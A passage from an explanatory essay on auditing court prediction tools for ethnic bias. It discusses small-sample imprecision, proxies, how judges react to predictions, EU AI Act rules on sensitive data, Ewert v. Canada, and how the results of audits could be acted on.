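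El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, audited a model that predicts which human rights an applicant to that court says a state has violated. Their data had no demographic labels, so they put a judgment in the minority group if it contained any of 23 keywords, such as "Roma", "Kurdish" or "refugee". This gave 136 minority judgments and 864 others in the test set. When they instead used software that recognizes the names of groups, the minority group shrank to 59 judgments. A document that mentions Kurds may concern an applicant who is not Kurdish, so both methods partly measure what a case is about rather than who brought it.

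Their groups were also too small for firm conclusions about some rights. They relied only on articles of the European Convention with more than 37 positive cases in the test set. That excluded Article 14, the ban on discrimination, which had 16 cases, and Article 9, freedom of religion, which had five. Minorities have particular reason to invoke both rights.

They then tried to reduce the bias by changing how the model learned. The share of positive predictions still differed by about 12 percentage points between the two ethnic groups. But the change made the explanations less faithful to how the model reached its predictions. An auditor who checked only the explanations would have seen a clear difference and might have concluded that the model's fairness had changed too.

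Even with perfect records, small minorities give imprecise results. Suppose a court suspends the sentences of 40 people from a particular minority in a year, and the tool wrongly predicted prison for eight of them. The measured false positive rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 32%. If the rate for everyone else is 10%, the auditor can't tell whether the tool is twice as harsh on the minority or no harsher. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases, which here means four years of records. ProPublica had the same problem with Native American defendants. After adjusting for factors such as earlier offences, it found that their odds of a higher score could be anywhere from slightly lower than white defendants' odds to about 18 times as high.

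Deleting ethnicity from the input only partly helps, because other details can reveal it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that an address can do so, and that in American criminal data even age correlates with race, because Black defendants tend to be younger. A counterfactual test can also miss the effect of such details. If an auditor changes the scooter thief's registration from rural to urban, the file still shows that he sleeps in a factory dormitory and left school at 15. A tool that is harsher on people who live in dormitories would give both versions the same sentence and pass the test, while migrant workers kept getting longer terms. The auditor could change all the related details together, but would then have to decide which of them the law allows to count. A fixed address, for example, may be relevant to whether someone can serve a suspended sentence.

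An audit of the tool alone also misses how judges respond to its predictions. In Virginia, judges departed from the advice toward longer sentences for Black defendants, and in Kentucky the same lenient advice helped white defendants more. Suppose a tool predicts seven months for locals and migrants alike, and judges then reduce the term to five months for locals only. An audit of the tool would find no disparity, but migrants would serve two months more. Judges can also correct a biased tool, in which case the audit would find a disparity that the sentences don't have. To detect either effect, the auditor needs the judgments as well as the predictions, and some cases in which the judge saw no prediction.

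### What the law allows and requires

European law lets organizations use special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, only on limited grounds. This made it hard for auditors to lawfully use the information they most needed. The EU's AI Act already had an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The amending law of July 2026, which also delayed the high-risk rules, widened this exception. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a new Article 4a, which permits the use of such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the wider legal basis matters to deployers, such as courts, as well as to providers.

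Before using sensitive data, an auditor must consider whether synthetic or other non-sensitive data would do. The auditor must then limit access to the sensitive data and further sharing of it, and delete it once the bias has been corrected. In January the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the scope narrow, according to the National Law Review. Their caution is understandable, since a court file that lists every defendant's ethnicity could itself be used to discriminate.

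Even with the change, a court that never asked defendants about their ethnicity still has no ethnicity records to analyse. The change also does not oblige anyone to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. The high-risk rules, which do require providers to check their data, start in December 2027. They cover a tool already on the market by then only if somebody modifies it substantially, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. A European court that bought a predictor today could therefore use it for more than three years before those rules applied to it.

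Canada's Supreme Court has gone further on one point, requiring an authority to find out whether a tool works for the people it is used on. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man (the Métis are one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving a long sentence in federal prison. The prison service used five tests to assess his risk of reoffending and whether he was a psychopath. York University's *Ewert v Canada* (2018) explains that a high-risk label can lead to segregation and a worse chance of parole, while low-risk prisoners get more access to rehabilitation and early release.

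Ewert complained that nobody had shown the tests to be valid for Indigenous people, and the service admitted that there were concerns. Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada* recounts that the service closed his complaint in 2005 with a promise to review its tools. Two courts relied on that promise when they ruled against him in 2007, but the service never completed the research.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken the law by continuing to use the tests without checking them. The statute that governs federal prisons requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The court did not find that the tests were biased, but it ruled that the service had to show that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. *Prison psychological tests must be fair to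 Indigenous inmates* (meadowlakeNOW, 2018) concludes that the service must review the tests or stop using them.

This rightly places the burden on the prison service, which has thousands of files, because a prisoner has no access to the data that would prove bias. In Loomis, by contrast, the Wisconsin justices knew that nobody had validated COMPAS for their state and let judges keep using it with a written caution. The Canadian reasoning would also count against giving a defendant in Kuala Lumpur a sentence based on cases from Sabah and Sarawak. But the duty comes from a prison statute, so it does not bind courts that use a predictor. Matychuk, in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, also describes how long it took to win a declaration about what the service should have done years before.

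### Who audits, how often, and when to stop

ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 risk tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, which found that in most cases only one or two American studies had checked a tool's validity, often run by the tool's developers. Developers know the system best and have the data, but they can also choose a measure that their product passes, as Northpointe was able to do with predictive parity. An outside auditor should therefore choose the measures and test cases, and publish them before seeing any results. El Kacemi and colleagues similarly decided in advance that a change of less than five percentage points would not count as a practical improvement.

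Outsiders need access to the data to run an audit, however. ProPublica could test COMPAS because Florida treats the scores as public records and new arrests are public too. To audit predicted judgments, an outsider would need each prediction and the judgment that followed, and only the court can supply both.

How often to audit a model depends on the type of test. A counterfactual test needs no new judgments, so an auditor can run thousands of altered cases whenever the developer retrains or replaces the model. An annual audit, like the one India's draft rules require, could leave a new version untested for months. Error rates take longer to measure, because the auditor has to wait for enough judgments about each group. Pooling judgments from several courts would speed this up, but it could hide harsher predictions for a minority in one city.

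Rules on AI in courts give very little guidance on what audit result should stop a tool from being used. India's draft makes audit findings decisive but sets no threshold. American employment law has a rule of thumb under which a hiring method is suspect if one group's success rate is below four fifths of another's. The tool in the prison example would fail this test, because it predicts prison for 50% of group A and 20% of group B. But it would fail even if group A had committed more serious crimes. Chouldechova considers a requirement of equal rates hard to justify in risk prediction, and it seems no easier to justify in predicting judgments.

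A court could instead attach different consequences to different findings. If changing only a defendant's ethnicity lengthens the average predicted term by more than a small set amount, the court should stop using the tool until the developer fixes it, because the difference has no legal justification. A gap in error rates should trigger an investigation with a deadline, since part of it may come from differences between the cases. If there are too few cases to draw any conclusion about a group, Ewert suggests that the court should not use the tool on that group at all. But withdrawing it for one minority would mean deciding that minority's cases by a different procedure, so the court might have to withdraw it for everyone. Losing a useful tool would be a serious loss, which gives the court a good reason to collect the missing evidence.

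Somebody also has to act on what an audit finds. The officials who bought the tool may not want to admit a mistake, and staff may depend on it by then. Permission to use the tool could expire every year unless a named official renews it and publishes the audit with the decision. The tool's use would then end if nobody acted, whereas Canada's prison service was able to keep its tests for more than a decade without acting.

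### Imperfect audits and unaudited judges

Defenders of audits can reply that a rough test is enough to catch a gross failure. They don't need to choose between predictive parity and equalized odds to reject a model whose sentences are off by 65 months. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a serious mistake in assembling its data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the figures on how often a high or low rating was right. But the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

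This reply is a convincing argument for doing audits, but a less convincing one for using them to justify keeping a tool in use. Passing an audit means that the auditor found no large difference on the attributes tested, among groups big enough to measure. Officials may be tempted to describe that as proof that the tool is fair.

Defenders can also fairly point out that a judge who works without software may be biased too, and that hardly anyone checks. One reason, according to *From Arraignment to Resolution*, is that clerks record much of what happens at hearings as free text that is hard to analyse in bulk. In some American cities volunteers sit in court and take notes, but they can cover only a small share of hearings.

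The same researchers used their prediction model to audit the court itself. In one domestic abuse case, the model gave a 99.5% chance that the judge would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the judge made no order. The clerk's note explained that the court had been prepared to make the order but had received no information about the victim. The police report may have lacked the information, or it may not have reached the court in time, and an observer could now press for a change. The researchers want people to use the model only on past cases and in the aggregate, never to influence a decision. Without that restriction, a court could send the same alert to a judge's superiors during a case, which would be something close to China's warning system.

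*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) modelled individual American judges and found that different factors mattered to each. For one judge, age ranked first, and whether immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold the defendant ranked second. For another, the defendant's sex ranked first and homelessness third, although another of the study's measures ranked homelessness far lower. Such a ranking does not prove that a judge acted unlawfully, but an auditor can use it to decide what to investigate.

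Software is easier to audit than a judge in one way, because an auditor can give a program the same case a thousand times with a single word changed. A judge who has decided a case cannot decide it afresh with a different defendant's name on the file. At best, researchers can give different versions to different judges, which takes many judges and shows only how they behave on average. So a court that replaced some of its judges' discretion with a tool's advice would at least be able to test that advice properly.

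An audit can show whether a tool makes a court fairer only if the court knows how its judges sentenced without it. If judges working alone gave migrants three months more than locals for the same theft, and the gap fell to one month with the tool, the tool would be biased but the court would still be fairer for using it. A court that audited only the tool would see the one-month gap and might withdraw the tool. To avoid this, the court should audit its own sentences before it buys a tool, and afterwards keep a random share of cases free of predictions. In France, outside researchers could give only limited help with that initial audit because of the ban on profiling named judges. They could compare whole courts but could not publish which judges had the largest gaps.
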